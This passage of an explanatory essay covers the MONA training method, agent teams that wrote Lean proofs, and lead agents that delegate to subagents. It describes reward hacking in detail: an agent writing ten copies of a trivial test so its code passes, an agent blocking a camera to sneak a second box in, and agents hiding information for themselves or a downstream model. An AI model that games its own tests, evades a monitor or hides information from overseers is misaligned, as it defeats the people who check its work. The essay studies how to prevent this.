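Here r(t) is the reward for the present step, T is the last step and E means the expected value. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. If an action earns nothing now but makes a large reward likely twenty steps later, training will reinforce it, even if no one understands why it works.

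MONA maximises only

r^I(t) + r^A(t)

The first term is the immediate reward for the step. The second is the *approval*, the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help the rest of the job. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing how the job turns out. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in a blog post also called *MONA*, describe this as getting the agent's foresight from the reward instead of from the optimisation.

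Theorem 3.1 in the paper states what each kind of agent has an incentive to influence. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over something if it could score higher by controlling that thing directly. This requires a causal chain from the agent's action, through that thing, to something that counts towards its score. For an ordinary agent choosing a step, such chains run through every later state and reward up to the end of the job. For a MONA agent, they run only through the immediate result of the action, the immediate reward and the approval. Later rewards do not count towards the MONA agent's score for this step, so it gains nothing by preparing for them.

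The overseer's approval is on the list, so the agent still has an incentive to make a step look better than it is. The theorem also covers only what training rewards, so an agent could still carry out a long scheme for some other reason.

### Ten copies of the same test

In the main experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each giving an input and the correct output, and then wrote code to pass them. A second copy of the model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. The code's reward was the share of tests it passed, minus 0.002 for each character. The agent was therefore writing the completion test for its own code.

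Farquhar and colleagues trained the model both ways with the same rewards, varying only whether the reward for the code also counted towards the tests. In an example with invented pass rates, a thorough set of tests and a trivial one each earn 0.2, but the code passes 70 percent of the thorough tests and all the trivial ones. Ignoring the length penalty, ordinary training gives the thorough tests a total of 0.9 and the trivial ones 1.2. MONA gives both 0.2, so it does not favour the trivial ones.

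After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was given a problem that required sorting a list. It wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its code returned the list unchanged, which passed every test and was eight characters shorter than code that sorted the list. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, on 649 training problems with 500 held back for evaluation, the MONA agent earned less training reward but did better on thorough tests that it had never seen.

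The model was already a good programmer, so to produce this contrast the researchers had to tell it to write incorrect solutions, which gave training something to improve. They think this subtly affected what the model learned.

MONA's reward did not favour thorough tests either. The agent probably wrote fairly varied tests because the original model tended to, and training did not discourage this. Where an overseer has no view on something, the result depends on the model's earlier tendencies, so a judgment about how much testing is enough could easily be made by default.

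An experiment on loan decisions had a similar result. Ordinary training taught the agent to pass itself hidden information that it was not supposed to use, but MONA did not.

### The camera and the boxes

The third experiment used a grid of 16 squares with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole. It earned a reward of 1 for each box that went in and lost 0.01 for each move, with a limit of 50 moves. A camera monitored the hole, and the game ended when it detected a box going in. But the agent could block the camera with one box, push the other in undetected, and then push in the first.

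Suppose the intended solution takes 10 moves and the hack takes 25. The intended solution earns 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 and the hack earns 2 − 0.25 = 1.75, so ordinary training teaches the hack. An agent that considers only the immediate reward learns neither, because every move gives a reward of −0.01 until a box is next to the hole.

The one-step agent learns from the approval which moves are worth making. To create the approval, the researchers wrote a second reward, which gave 1 for the first box and subtracted 1 for any further box. They calculated the best policy under this reward and the value of each position to an agent following that policy. The approval uses these values much as a robot in Dietterich's maze would use the values of the doors. With accurate approval, the MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped. Even an agent that always hacked at the start of training unlearned the hack.

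They also tried settings between the two methods, in which the agent optimised over several steps. Longer horizons helped when the approval was inaccurate, but also made the hack more likely. The horizon could safely be longer when the hack needed more boxes and therefore more moves. Outside a toy example, nobody knows in advance how many steps the shortest hack takes.

The researchers had already put the judgment that a second box was bad into the approval, so the agent did not need to learn why. The paper also proves that if the approval correctly gives the value of the best way to continue, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the original reward. For an open-ended goal, nobody can calculate that value, just as nobody can calculate the values of the doors.

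### Helen's approval and Tom's

Suppose Helen and Tom each train an assistant from the same starting model on the same four daily tasks. The immediate reward depends only on whether the assistant makes an arrangement correctly, so it is the same for every option. They agree on how many safety points the safer option adds and how many independence points the freer option adds. But when giving approval, Helen counts each safety point double, while Tom counts each independence point double.

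| Task | Safer option | Freer option | Safety added by the safer option | Independence added by the freer option | Helen trains | Tom trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch | Delivered meal | He cooks | 2 | 3 | Delivered meal (4 to 3) | He cooks (6 to 2) |
| Bath | Carer in the room | Alone, with the rail | 3 | 2 | Carer (6 to 2) | Alone (4 to 3) |
| Friends | A friend visits | Taxi to the club | 2 | 3 | Visit (4 to 3) | Taxi (6 to 2) |
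| Medicines | Pill box with an alarm | Plain pill box | 4 | 1 | Alarm (8 to 1) | Alarm (4 to 2) |

The disagreement makes no difference to the medicines, but it changes the other three tasks. After a year, one man has eaten delivered meals and seen his friends at home, while the other has cooked for himself and gone to the club. Neither assistant planned a year ahead or needed a view about what makes a good old age. The value judgment moved to the overseer, whose ranking of safety and independence affected every score.

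An overseer's mistakes spread in the same way. Suppose the cooker switches itself off when a pan boils dry, so a delivered meal adds only 1 point of safety. Her father should then cook, by 3 to 2 on Helen's own ranking. But Helen doesn't know about the switch, so she keeps approving the delivered meals. An ordinary agent rewarded for her father's actual safety and independence might find out that cooking works well. The MONA agent gets no reward for how the cooking turns out, so it keeps ordering meals until someone corrects Helen. A narrow overseer, such as a hospital that gives no points for independence, would train the agent to choose the safer option in all four rows.

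Occasional slips do less damage than repeated ones. In the discussion below the blog post, Rohin Shah, one of the researchers, imagined an agent booking a restaurant table. If an inattentive overseer approves a click on "Menu", they can approve going back at the next step, and the agent still books the table, only a little less efficiently. The agent recovers because the overseer does not make the same mistake twice. Helen's belief about the cooker, or a hospital's neglect of independence, leads to the same mistake every day.

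Like Christiano's assistants, the trained assistant may still learn much of Helen's ranking, because it has to predict her approval in situations she never scored. MONA removes the need to state the ranking in advance, but someone still has to apply it whenever a step involves a tradeoff. If Helen gives quick reactions, the assistant learns from those rather than from what she would prefer on reflection.

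### Why the overseer may not look at the results

Helen could try to fix her mistake by waiting to see how each choice turns out before she scores it, but this would give the assistant a reason to influence the result, and hacks that need two steps would become worthwhile again. Suppose she scores each week by how cheerful her father sounds on the phone on Sunday. The assistant could then raise its score by arranging a treat every Saturday.

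Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this in the loan experiment by having a separate, fixed model finish the job and using its score as the approval. The agent learned to plant hints for that model, and the multi-step hack came back even though the agent was still optimising only one step.

The researchers arrange the kinds of approval by how much each depends on outcomes. The most cautious overseer approves a step only if it would help her finish the job herself. This is very restrictive because she has to know how to do the whole job. The researchers expect it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful the step will be if the agent carries on, without watching what the agent does next. They used this kind of approval in the two language-model experiments. At the other extreme, the overseer lets the whole job run and scores each step by the final result, which is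 ordinary reinforcement learning.

Delegating the prediction is riskier than it looks. An overseer could use a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes, to estimate how well a step will turn out. If traders notice that the agent is hiding useful information in its notes, they will correctly bet on a high reward. The overseer would then approve the hidden information without knowing it was there.

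### What the method gives up

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the programming experiment, an agent could pass by writing code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues saw this in some cases, and the penalty for long code removed the incentive to do it. They argue that one-step hacks are usually easier to detect and less harmful than multi-step ones, so a method that leaves only one-step hacks is progress.

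That depends on what counts as a step, which somebody has to choose. They advise making a step the largest unit the overseer can judge accurately, but smaller than any action that could do unacceptable damage on its own. The rule works for lunches, but selling the father's house takes one signature, and no smaller step in the sale has the same consequences. To approve or reject the sale, the overseer has to make the same forecasts and the same ranking as the hospital does when choosing between the care home and the father's own house.

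MONA also loses good strategies that the overseer cannot follow. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only afterwards that it was brilliant. A MONA agent would probably never learn such a move, because nobody would approve it in time. The agent could explain an unfamiliar plan before the overseer scores it, but it would then have a reason to make its explanations persuasive rather than accurate. Losing such a move in Go has no benefit, since everyone agrees on what winning is. But when the reward may be wrong, a baffling strategy with a high score might be brilliant or a hack, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

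A one-step agent is also not guaranteed to avoid long hacks, because each step of one might happen to look good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues take seriously a concern, largely from Richard Ngo, that an agent might work out its own aims while doing a task and choose a step that commits its later actions to them. They did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks developers could usually notice and correct.

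### The 2026 reproduction

The camera experiment used approval calculated from a reward that was correct by definition. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, March 2026) examined what happens when a program has to learn the approval from examples instead.

Heath, an independent researcher, first checked the original contrast using data the DeepMind team had released, without repeating the full training. He then trained one simple model to predict whether a move belonged to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it belonged to the hack. He used the first prediction minus the second as the approval. The table compares the best learned overseer with the released results.

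| | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (released data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval (released data) | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

With the learned overseer, the agent never hacked, but it also did the job only about one time in eight. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The learned overseer may have steered the agent away from the hack, or its scores may have been too inaccurate to teach the agent anything.

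Training was also very short, with 1,536 steps in the best run compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings only once. Longer training could have produced a competent agent or brought the hack back. So the 11.9 percent is weak evidence about learned overseers in general, but it shows that the 99.9 percent depended on more than keeping the agent short-sighted.

### Judging a step before its consequences

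Language-model experiments in late 2026 suggest how much an overseer loses by scoring steps in advance. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated household where an agent might have to put a heated mug on a table. The agent has to heat the mug first, but agents tend to put it down cold because the table is nearby.

Liu and colleagues asked six models whether actions from attempts that eventually succeeded had helped, showing them either the events up to each action or the whole episode. One model, JEV, gave the actions an average score of 0.41 when it saw only the events up to each action and 0.59 when it saw the whole episode. The other five models also gave higher scores with hindsight. They then used JEV's scores to help train a small language model. On tasks where the order mattered, the trained model succeeded 86.8 percent of the time when JEV had seen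 whole episodes and judged whether each action helped. Its success rate was 6.9 to 16.2 percentage points lower with other combinations of question and context.

This was not a test of MONA, because the agent also received a reward for finishing the task. Hindsight was fairly safe here, since the simulator reliably checks whether the mug is hot and on the table. An overseer who gave up hindsight here would lose useful information for little protection. Helen has more reason to give it up, because the reports she would rely on are easier to influence than the simulator's check.

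Even without multi-step hacks, a model can still learn to game the overseer. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers trained chatbots against a model that had learned to imitate people's preferences. The chatbots learned to game that model, for instance by asking several questions in one reply. Some of the same tricks appeared whether the chatbots were trained on single replies or on whole conversations.

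One way to strengthen the overseer is to give it an opponent's arguments. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that when an AI judge supplied the reward, a model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Training models to argue against each other in front of the judge reduced this problem and raised the best accuracy they reached. The researchers could measure accuracy because the tasks had correct answers. In Helen's case, an opponent could point out that the cooker switches itself off, and she would change her score for lunch. But no opponent could settle how she ranks safety against independence.

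## Computer-checked proofs written by teams of agents

A program can check every step of a mathematical proof, though no program can check whether Helen's father is having a good old age. In 2026, teams of AI agents wrote two enormous proofs by splitting them into thousands of small pieces, and a program could check whether each piece was finished without anyone having to say what they valued. These projects are the best evidence for the hope that agents can complete small tasks without relying on the principal's values.

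### How Lean checks a proof

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2. Suppose someone found a solution for n = 15. Since a¹⁵ equals (a⁵)³, the numbers a⁵, b⁵ and c⁵ would be a solution for n = 3. Every n greater than 2 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime, so the theorem splits into three smaller statements, or *lemmas*:

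- There is no solution for n = 4.
- There is no solution when n is an odd prime.
- A solution for any other n would give a solution for one of those exponents.

Both teams worked in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. An agent assigned the first lemma states it in Lean, where every term has an exact definition, and then writes a proof. Lean's core, the *kernel*, accepts a step only if it follows from what came before by one of a fixed set of rules, such as the rule that if P holds and P implies Q, then Q holds. If any step breaks the rules, the kernel rejects the proof. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry", but Lean then reports that the proof is incomplete.

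The agent working on n = 4 doesn't need to know how another agent handles the odd primes or why anyone wants the theorem. It also doesn't need to know anyone's preferences, whereas even fitting a bath rail required knowing a few of Helen's father's.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995. It is 129 pages long and relies on a great deal of earlier work, most of which nobody had written in Lean. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a community effort to write a proof in Lean since 2024, with funding until 2029. Such projects are slow when people write the code. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier one, on a theorem of Peter Scholze's, that took about eighteen months.

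In August 2026, Anthropic's agents finished a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how they divided the work. Each task was a "card" with one statement to prove, and a shared graph linked that statement to the smaller ones its proof relied on. Any agent could split a card further. Before anyone tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true. On the last morning, for example, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only reasoned about.

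The graph mattered a good deal. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, several earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, the platform that maintains the graph.

People wrote only one line of the mathematics, the statement of the theorem. Tianyi Peng, the researcher directing the work, occasionally suggested priorities, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". These suggestions were planning decisions, not value judgments, because they could only affect how soon the agents reached a goal that everyone on the project shared. The agents' planning mistakes were also about facts, such as expecting one step to take weeks when it took two hours and sixteen minutes.

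After the last card closed, the proof still had to be checked as a whole. The platform had tested each card only against the statements directly below it. If one agent had proved lemma A from lemma B, and another had proved B from A, both cards could have passed despite the circular reasoning. Anthropic therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform as a single project of about 13 million lines. That build would have failed if the final theorem had depended on a gap or on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A second checker, written independently of Lean's kernel, also accepted the proof. This was a sensible precaution, because Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean bug, since patched, that made a bogus short proof appear correct.

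Anthropic later repeated the project with 1,000 agents and no researcher directing them. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reports that this took 28.7 hours and a third as many output tokens as the original project. The agents started with the final theorem, 59 milestones on the way to it, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. They still had to organise themselves and write most of the proof, but someone else had chosen its main pieces.

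### Fifteen thousand pages of group theory

The second project was larger. In mathematics, a *group* is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The finite *simple* groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and they consist of several infinite families and 26 exceptions. About 100 people proved that this list is complete, in more than 500 articles totalling roughly 15,000 pages.

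Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents that rewrote the proof of the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. The agents took 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines. The system split the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks, according to *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu). *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, shows the blueprint that the agents received at the start, which draws on 139 papers and books.

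The work exposed many errors in the published proof. Most were minor, such as misprints or missing conditions, but Axiom counted 34 that were more serious. The worst was in a 1986 argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. A key claim in it was false, and Huxiu names a group that violates the claim. The project worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification, to prove a new theorem that gave another way to reach the same result. The parts of the proof that relied on the Unbalanced Group Theorem did not need to change, because they depended only on the theorem being true.

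### Why the parts add up

Mai and colleagues had to hope that parts judged to be good would make a good whole, and their restaurant assistant showed how that could fail. In Lean, combining the parts requires a proof. An agent that splits a theorem into three lemmas must show that together they imply the theorem, and the kernel checks this like any other step. The proof fails if the planner leaves out the odd primes, but Helen gets no such warning if her planner leaves out company.

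It also doesn't matter which proof of a lemma an agent finds. A human reviewer noticed that Anthropic's agents had followed an argument from a 1977 paper by Barry Mazur instead of his better-known one from 1978, but nobody had to change anything. Proving a lemma is close to Marthi and colleagues' subtask with only one possible ending, because the rest of the proof depends only on whether the lemma holds.

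People also set the goal before the work began. Everyone who wants a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for whatever reason, can accept the same completion test. The Pentagon's planners, by contrast, had to choose their own stopping rule. So within the Lean projects, many planning decisions stopped being value judgments instead of moving to someone else. But this assumes that a checked proof of the stated theorem is what the principal wants.

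### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Suppose the person who wrote the goal had accidentally required a, b and c all to be odd. The theorem would then take one line to prove, because the sum of two odd numbers is even. Lean would accept the proof, and the proof would be correct, but the theorem would not be the intended one.

Making the statement too strong is easier to catch than making it too weak. If the statement allowed a to be zero, for example, the agents could never finish the proof, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³ would be a counterexample.

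Fermat's Last Theorem is fairly safe from this because it mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers. Anthropic also used a separate tool to confirm that its statement of the theorem matched a reference version. The agents defined many complicated objects along the way, but a bad definition could not weaken the final theorem because the theorem does not mention those objects.

The classification is more exposed to errors in definitions, since it states that every finite simple group is on a list, and someone has to define everything on that list. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019), a presentation, shows an earlier attempt to state the theorem in Lean, with definitions of most of the 26 exceptions. If the definition of one of the infinite families were broad enough to cover every simple group, the theorem would be trivial. Lean can't check that the definitions are the intended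 ones, but a specialist can, with far less work than reading 15,000 pages.

Translating old papers raises the same problem at every lemma. Mathematicians often leave out conditions their readers would assume, and two authors may define the same term differently. 韩 (Han, 2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, describes a Tsinghua University team that had formalised four major theorems from the classification by August 2026. The team's system pauses at doubtful passages so that a person can decide how to proceed. These decisions are mostly about what an author meant, so knowledge of the field can usually settle them.

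### Thirteen million lines without comments

Lean also doesn't check whether people can read the proof. Anthropic published Claude's assessment, which lists the proof's faults. Anthropic removed the agents' notes because they mixed mathematics with bookkeeping, so the released files have no comments. The well-known theorems appear only in the restricted forms that this proof needed, so other mathematicians can't cite them as the general results. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files are word-for-word copies of a statement in another file, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.

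The repetition comes directly from the split. Each agent had to prove its card, and copying a lemma was an easy way to do that. No card required the whole library to be short or pleasant to use. Once someone cares about those qualities, a lemma has more than one possible ending, much as the taxi did when Dietterich's successors added a fuel gauge. The second run produced a proof one-seventh as long, perhaps partly because it started with 47 finished lemmas, but Lean's check gives the same result for both proofs.

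One could add tests for how a proof is written. Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics, already limits the length of files and requires explanatory notes on major theorems. A program can check that a note exists, but a person has to judge whether it helps. Mathlib also expects contributors to understand everything an AI has written for them. Anthropic's agents have already proved the theorem that Buzzard's group is working on, but the group still has years of work to do because it is writing its code for people to read, reuse and maintain.

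In Anthropic's announcement, Buzzard nevertheless calls the result an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement" and says that such AI-written proofs are now robust enough to build on. According to The Next Web, he also said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. These remarks are compatible if the first is about the technique and the second is about what a mathematician would learn from the proof.

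### What the Fields medallists wanted

On 11 September 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. After a solution appears, mathematicians normally spend years discussing and simplifying it, ideally until a student can learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that a flood of machine-made answers will interrupt this process.

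The declaration mentions neither of the Lean projects, and Axiom announced its result six weeks later. But the declaration's distinction between checking a proof and understanding it changes how complete both projects look. Anthropic had finished within two days of the last card closing if the goal was a checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but 13 million lines without comments do very little to help people understand why the theorem is true. The agents had themselves benefited from the slower process of building human understanding, because they followed a simplified account of Wiles's argument that three mathematicians had written for human readers.

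Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, explains his position in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026). He writes that some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, while others want the reverse, and he does not think either group is wrong. He agrees that people learn from working on problems they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, failed, and discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers that helped him years later, a benefit that checking his proof in Lean would not have measured.

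If Gowers is right, choosing proof or understanding as the goal is a value judgment, and so is choosing which theorem to work on. The checker applies the same test to a famous theorem and a dull one. Willison (2026) quotes Terence Tao, who worries that AI is using up the supply of good open problems, and that even a rumour that someone is working on one can now attract a huge AI effort to solve it first. A company that picks a target therefore also decides what is left for others to discover.

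The companies have a good case, particularly for checking proofs that already exist. A reviewer found a serious gap in Wiles's first version about two months into an intensive check, and Wiles needed a year to repair it. The errors in the classification went undetected for much longer. Anthropic argues that automatic checking will reduce the burden on referees as AI produces more mathematics, and it says a formal proof should not replace an explanation that people can follow. Formalising a known theorem also doesn't use up an open problem, so Tao's complaint applies less to these two projects than to the race for new results.

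Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a broader defence in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they do not fully understand, and that no individual can absorb the whole proof of the classification. He thinks machine proofs will make people think harder about what is worth understanding. In the other response, M. Levent Doğan agrees with the medallists that understanding matters most. But he points out that universities and journals have long rewarded mathematicians for output, and argues that it would be odd to blame machines for becoming very good at producing it.

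A company that adopted the medallists' goal could not reach it by adding one more card to each lemma. Even if agents explained all 29,511 theorems clearly and a mathematician approved every explanation, the mathematician might still not see why Fermat's equation has no solutions. Someone would have to choose the few dozen ideas a reader needs, and the right selection for a student would probably bore a specialist.

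## Teams of AI agents under a lead agent

Lean rejects a plan that leaves out the odd primes, but nothing similar checks the plan when someone asks an AI system to compare care agencies or run a shop. Companies now also use teams of agents for this kind of work. One language model, the *lead agent*, splits the request, gives the parts to other agents (*subagents*), and combines their results. As the planner, it can make all three planning decisions within minutes, and it also does the allocating that worried Ngo about Drexler's services.

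### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a Claude feature that searches the web and a user's own files. The lead agent plans its approach to the question and saves the plan in case its context fills up and it loses the start of its work. It then creates subagents that search in parallel. After reading their findings, it either creates more subagents or ends the search. A separate agent then adds the citations.

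At first the lead agent gave its subagents short instructions, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic's engineers then taught the lead agent to give each subagent an objective, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task. This stops the duplication, but a lead agent that writes "2025 only" has also decided that the user doesn't want the history. When the user's question doesn't make that obvious, the lead agent is guessing.

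The engineers also had to supply a preference that nobody had thought to state. Human testers noticed that the agents kept choosing pages written to rank highly in search engines over academic papers and personal blogs, so the engineers added guidance on source quality. A stranger could collect a local preference like this in an afternoon, but in this case someone had to see bad results first.

The second planning decision is how much work a question deserves. Early versions judged this badly, once creating 50 subagents for simple queries, so the engineers wrote rules for it into the lead agent's instructions. The examples in this table are Helen's.

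| Kind of question | Agents | Tool calls for each agent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fact | 1 | 3–10 | Does her father's cooker switch itself off? |
| Direct comparison | 2–4 | 10–15 | Which of two brands of biscuit has less salt? |
| Complex research | More than 10 | Not fixed | How could he stay in his own house? |

The rules set effort by how complicated a question is, not by how much the answer matters. Helen would accept a mistake about the biscuits, but a mistake about the cooker could start a fire. The rules still give the biscuits at least twice as many searches. The engineers wanted to prevent waste and probably didn't mean to give biscuits priority over a fire risk. A user who cares about an answer more than its complexity suggests has to say so.

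The lead agent also decides when it has found enough. When the engineers watched early agents work step by step, they saw some continue after finding a sufficient answer and others search endlessly for sources that did not exist. To measure progress, the engineers had another language model score the finished reports on accuracy, citations, completeness, source quality and sensible tool use. "Completeness" means covering every aspect the user asked for. If Helen asks how to keep her father safe at home, a report that omits companionship can get full marks.

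### What the team costs

On Anthropic's internal research test, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 did 90.2 percent better than Claude Opus 4 alone, a gain that would raise a score of 40 to about 76. In one test, the system had to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, a list of large American firms. The team split up the companies and found the answer, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. The task is easy to split because each company's board can be looked up without knowing the others.

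But part of the gain comes from using more tokens, not from splitting the work well. A team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, Anthropic found that the number of tokens alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. It concludes that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. A fairer test of the splitting itself would let the single agent use as many tokens as the team, though it may run out of context first.

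Anthropic warned that teams only make sense when a task is valuable enough to pay for the extra tokens, and that they were a poor fit for work with many dependencies between agents, including most programming. Teams can now do much more programming, at least where a shared graph keeps track of the tasks. Agents using such a graph have written millions of lines of Lean. Whether a task is worth the extra tokens is still an open question, because the lead agent usually doesn't know what a better answer would be worth to the person asking.

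### A price for a right answer

Some research systems from 2026 make the price explicit. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AOrchestra*, built a lead agent that can take only two kinds of action. It can delegate, which means choosing a subagent's instructions, background information, tools and model, or it can finish and give its answer. It never does any of the work itself. They write its objective as maximising

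E[ 1{success} − λ × cost ]

where 1{success} is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The number λ (lambda) says how much chance of success the lead agent should give up to save a dollar. At λ = 0.1, an extra dollar has to raise the chance of a right answer by at least 10 percentage points, which amounts to valuing a right answer at $10. At λ = 0.3, a right answer is worth about $3.33.

Ruan and colleagues tested the system on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions require several steps of searching and reasoning. Using their figures for two choices of subagent, one can calculate which choice is better at each price:

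| Subagents' model | Right answers | Average cost per question | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.00% | $0.79 | **0.72** | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.87% | $0.14 | 0.66 | **0.64** |

The better choice changes at λ ≈ 0.19, where a right answer is worth about $5.36.

Suppose Helen asks what help her father can get with transport. The cheaper team finds that he qualifies for a free bus pass. The more expensive team also finds that his council gives taxi vouchers to people who, like him, can't walk to a bus stop. Helen learns about the vouchers at λ = 0.1 but not at λ = 0.3. The answer without them costs 65 cents less and looks just as complete. Helen might happily have paid $50 for the fuller answer, since it bears on whether her father keeps his car, but she never saw λ, and whoever set it didn't know about her father.

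A single λ also puts the same price on every question. One remedy is to let the user set the price, or at least say which questions matter. That would take Helen a few seconds, and she wouldn't need to be precise, because any price above $5.36 leads to the same choice in this example.

Ruan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite the lead agent's instructions over five rounds to make it more economical, and compare the versions. The prompt told Claude to decide which version was better overall, considering both performance and cost, but did not say how much performance to give up for a given saving. The resulting lead agent got 75.15 percent of the questions right at $0.57 each, compared with 72.12 percent at $0.70 before. Since it was both more accurate and cheaper, the final result did not depend on how the two were weighed. But if a cheaper version had answered fewer questions correctly,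 Claude would have had to decide for itself whether the saving was worth the loss in accuracy.

In *E3-ORCH*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a lead agent with separate weights for performance, cost and "planning completeness". When they removed the reward for low cost, the subagents used 24 to 82 percent more tokens and performance fell slightly. The extra tokens were mostly waste, so saving money didn't reduce performance. A cost weight therefore doesn't always involve a hard tradeoff, and a developer can check whether it does by training the system with and without it. The term "planning completeness" is misleading, because a plan gets this reward if it has the right format and the agents can carry it out, even if it leaves out half of what the user wanted.

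The AOrchestra experiments also showed that subagents did best when given only a selection of the lead agent's background information. On 50 GAIA questions, Ruan and colleagues report success rates of 86 percent with no background, 84 percent with all of it and 96 percent with a selection, though their own results by difficulty imply 84, 84 and 92. This supports the hope that subagents need only a little information, provided that the lead agent can tell which information to pass on.

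### When the money runs out

A budget forces every team to stop eventually, and stopping is easy to confuse with success. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), one agent plans the whole job while others manage its parts. A part counts as completed when work on it stops, but the system records separately whether that work resolved the question. If the budget runs out first, the system summarises the evidence and lists what remains unresolved. Helen would then read "we found no lift to the club on Thursdays, but did not finish checking", which is much more useful than "there is no lift to the club".

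The planner also waits to split later parts of the job until it has the results they depend on. If one part finds out who wrote a paper, for example, the planner can then write tasks about those people. With this design the system answered 89.73 percent of the BrowseComp questions, 2.45 points more than a team without it. Before using a split, the system checks whether the pieces cover the task they came from. A BrowseComp question contains the requirements its answer must meet. For "look after my father", whether the pieces cover the task depends on whether looking after him includes keeping him company. If the planner leaves company out, it will also be missing from the list of unresolved requirements.

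One of the AOrchestra examples shows that stopping involves a choice even when there is a right answer. The task was to count how many figures in a museum's set of twelve Chinese zodiac animals had a visible hand. By the seventh of its ten permitted attempts, the lead agent had a tentative answer of 11, because the snake's hands were hidden in its sleeves. It used the remaining attempts to check the other animals, then answered 11, which was correct. The whole search cost $3.06. The last attempts didn't change the answer, but there was no way to tell beforehand that they wouldn't. Whether they were worth the money depends on how bad a wrong answer would have been, which is probably not very bad for a quiz question about a museum.

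Researchers can at least find out which planning decision caused a failure. In *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration*, Wu and Lu (2026) train a planner to split the task without information about the available workers, then choose one worker, several working separately, a debate or a review for each part. By keeping the split fixed and varying the staffing, they can tell whether the staffing was at fault. Helen could use the same method by asking for two budgets for one list of tasks, but she would have to read both and decide which she preferred, because she lacks the automatic scoring that Wu and Lu use.

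### Claude runs a shop

Most of these tests have a reference answer. In 2025 Anthropic ran a more open-ended one with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems. They had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payments. The staff called the shopkeeper Claudius. It chose the stock, set the prices, reordered products and answered customers' messages. In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes its instructions, which were to "generate profits" by stocking popular products and included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

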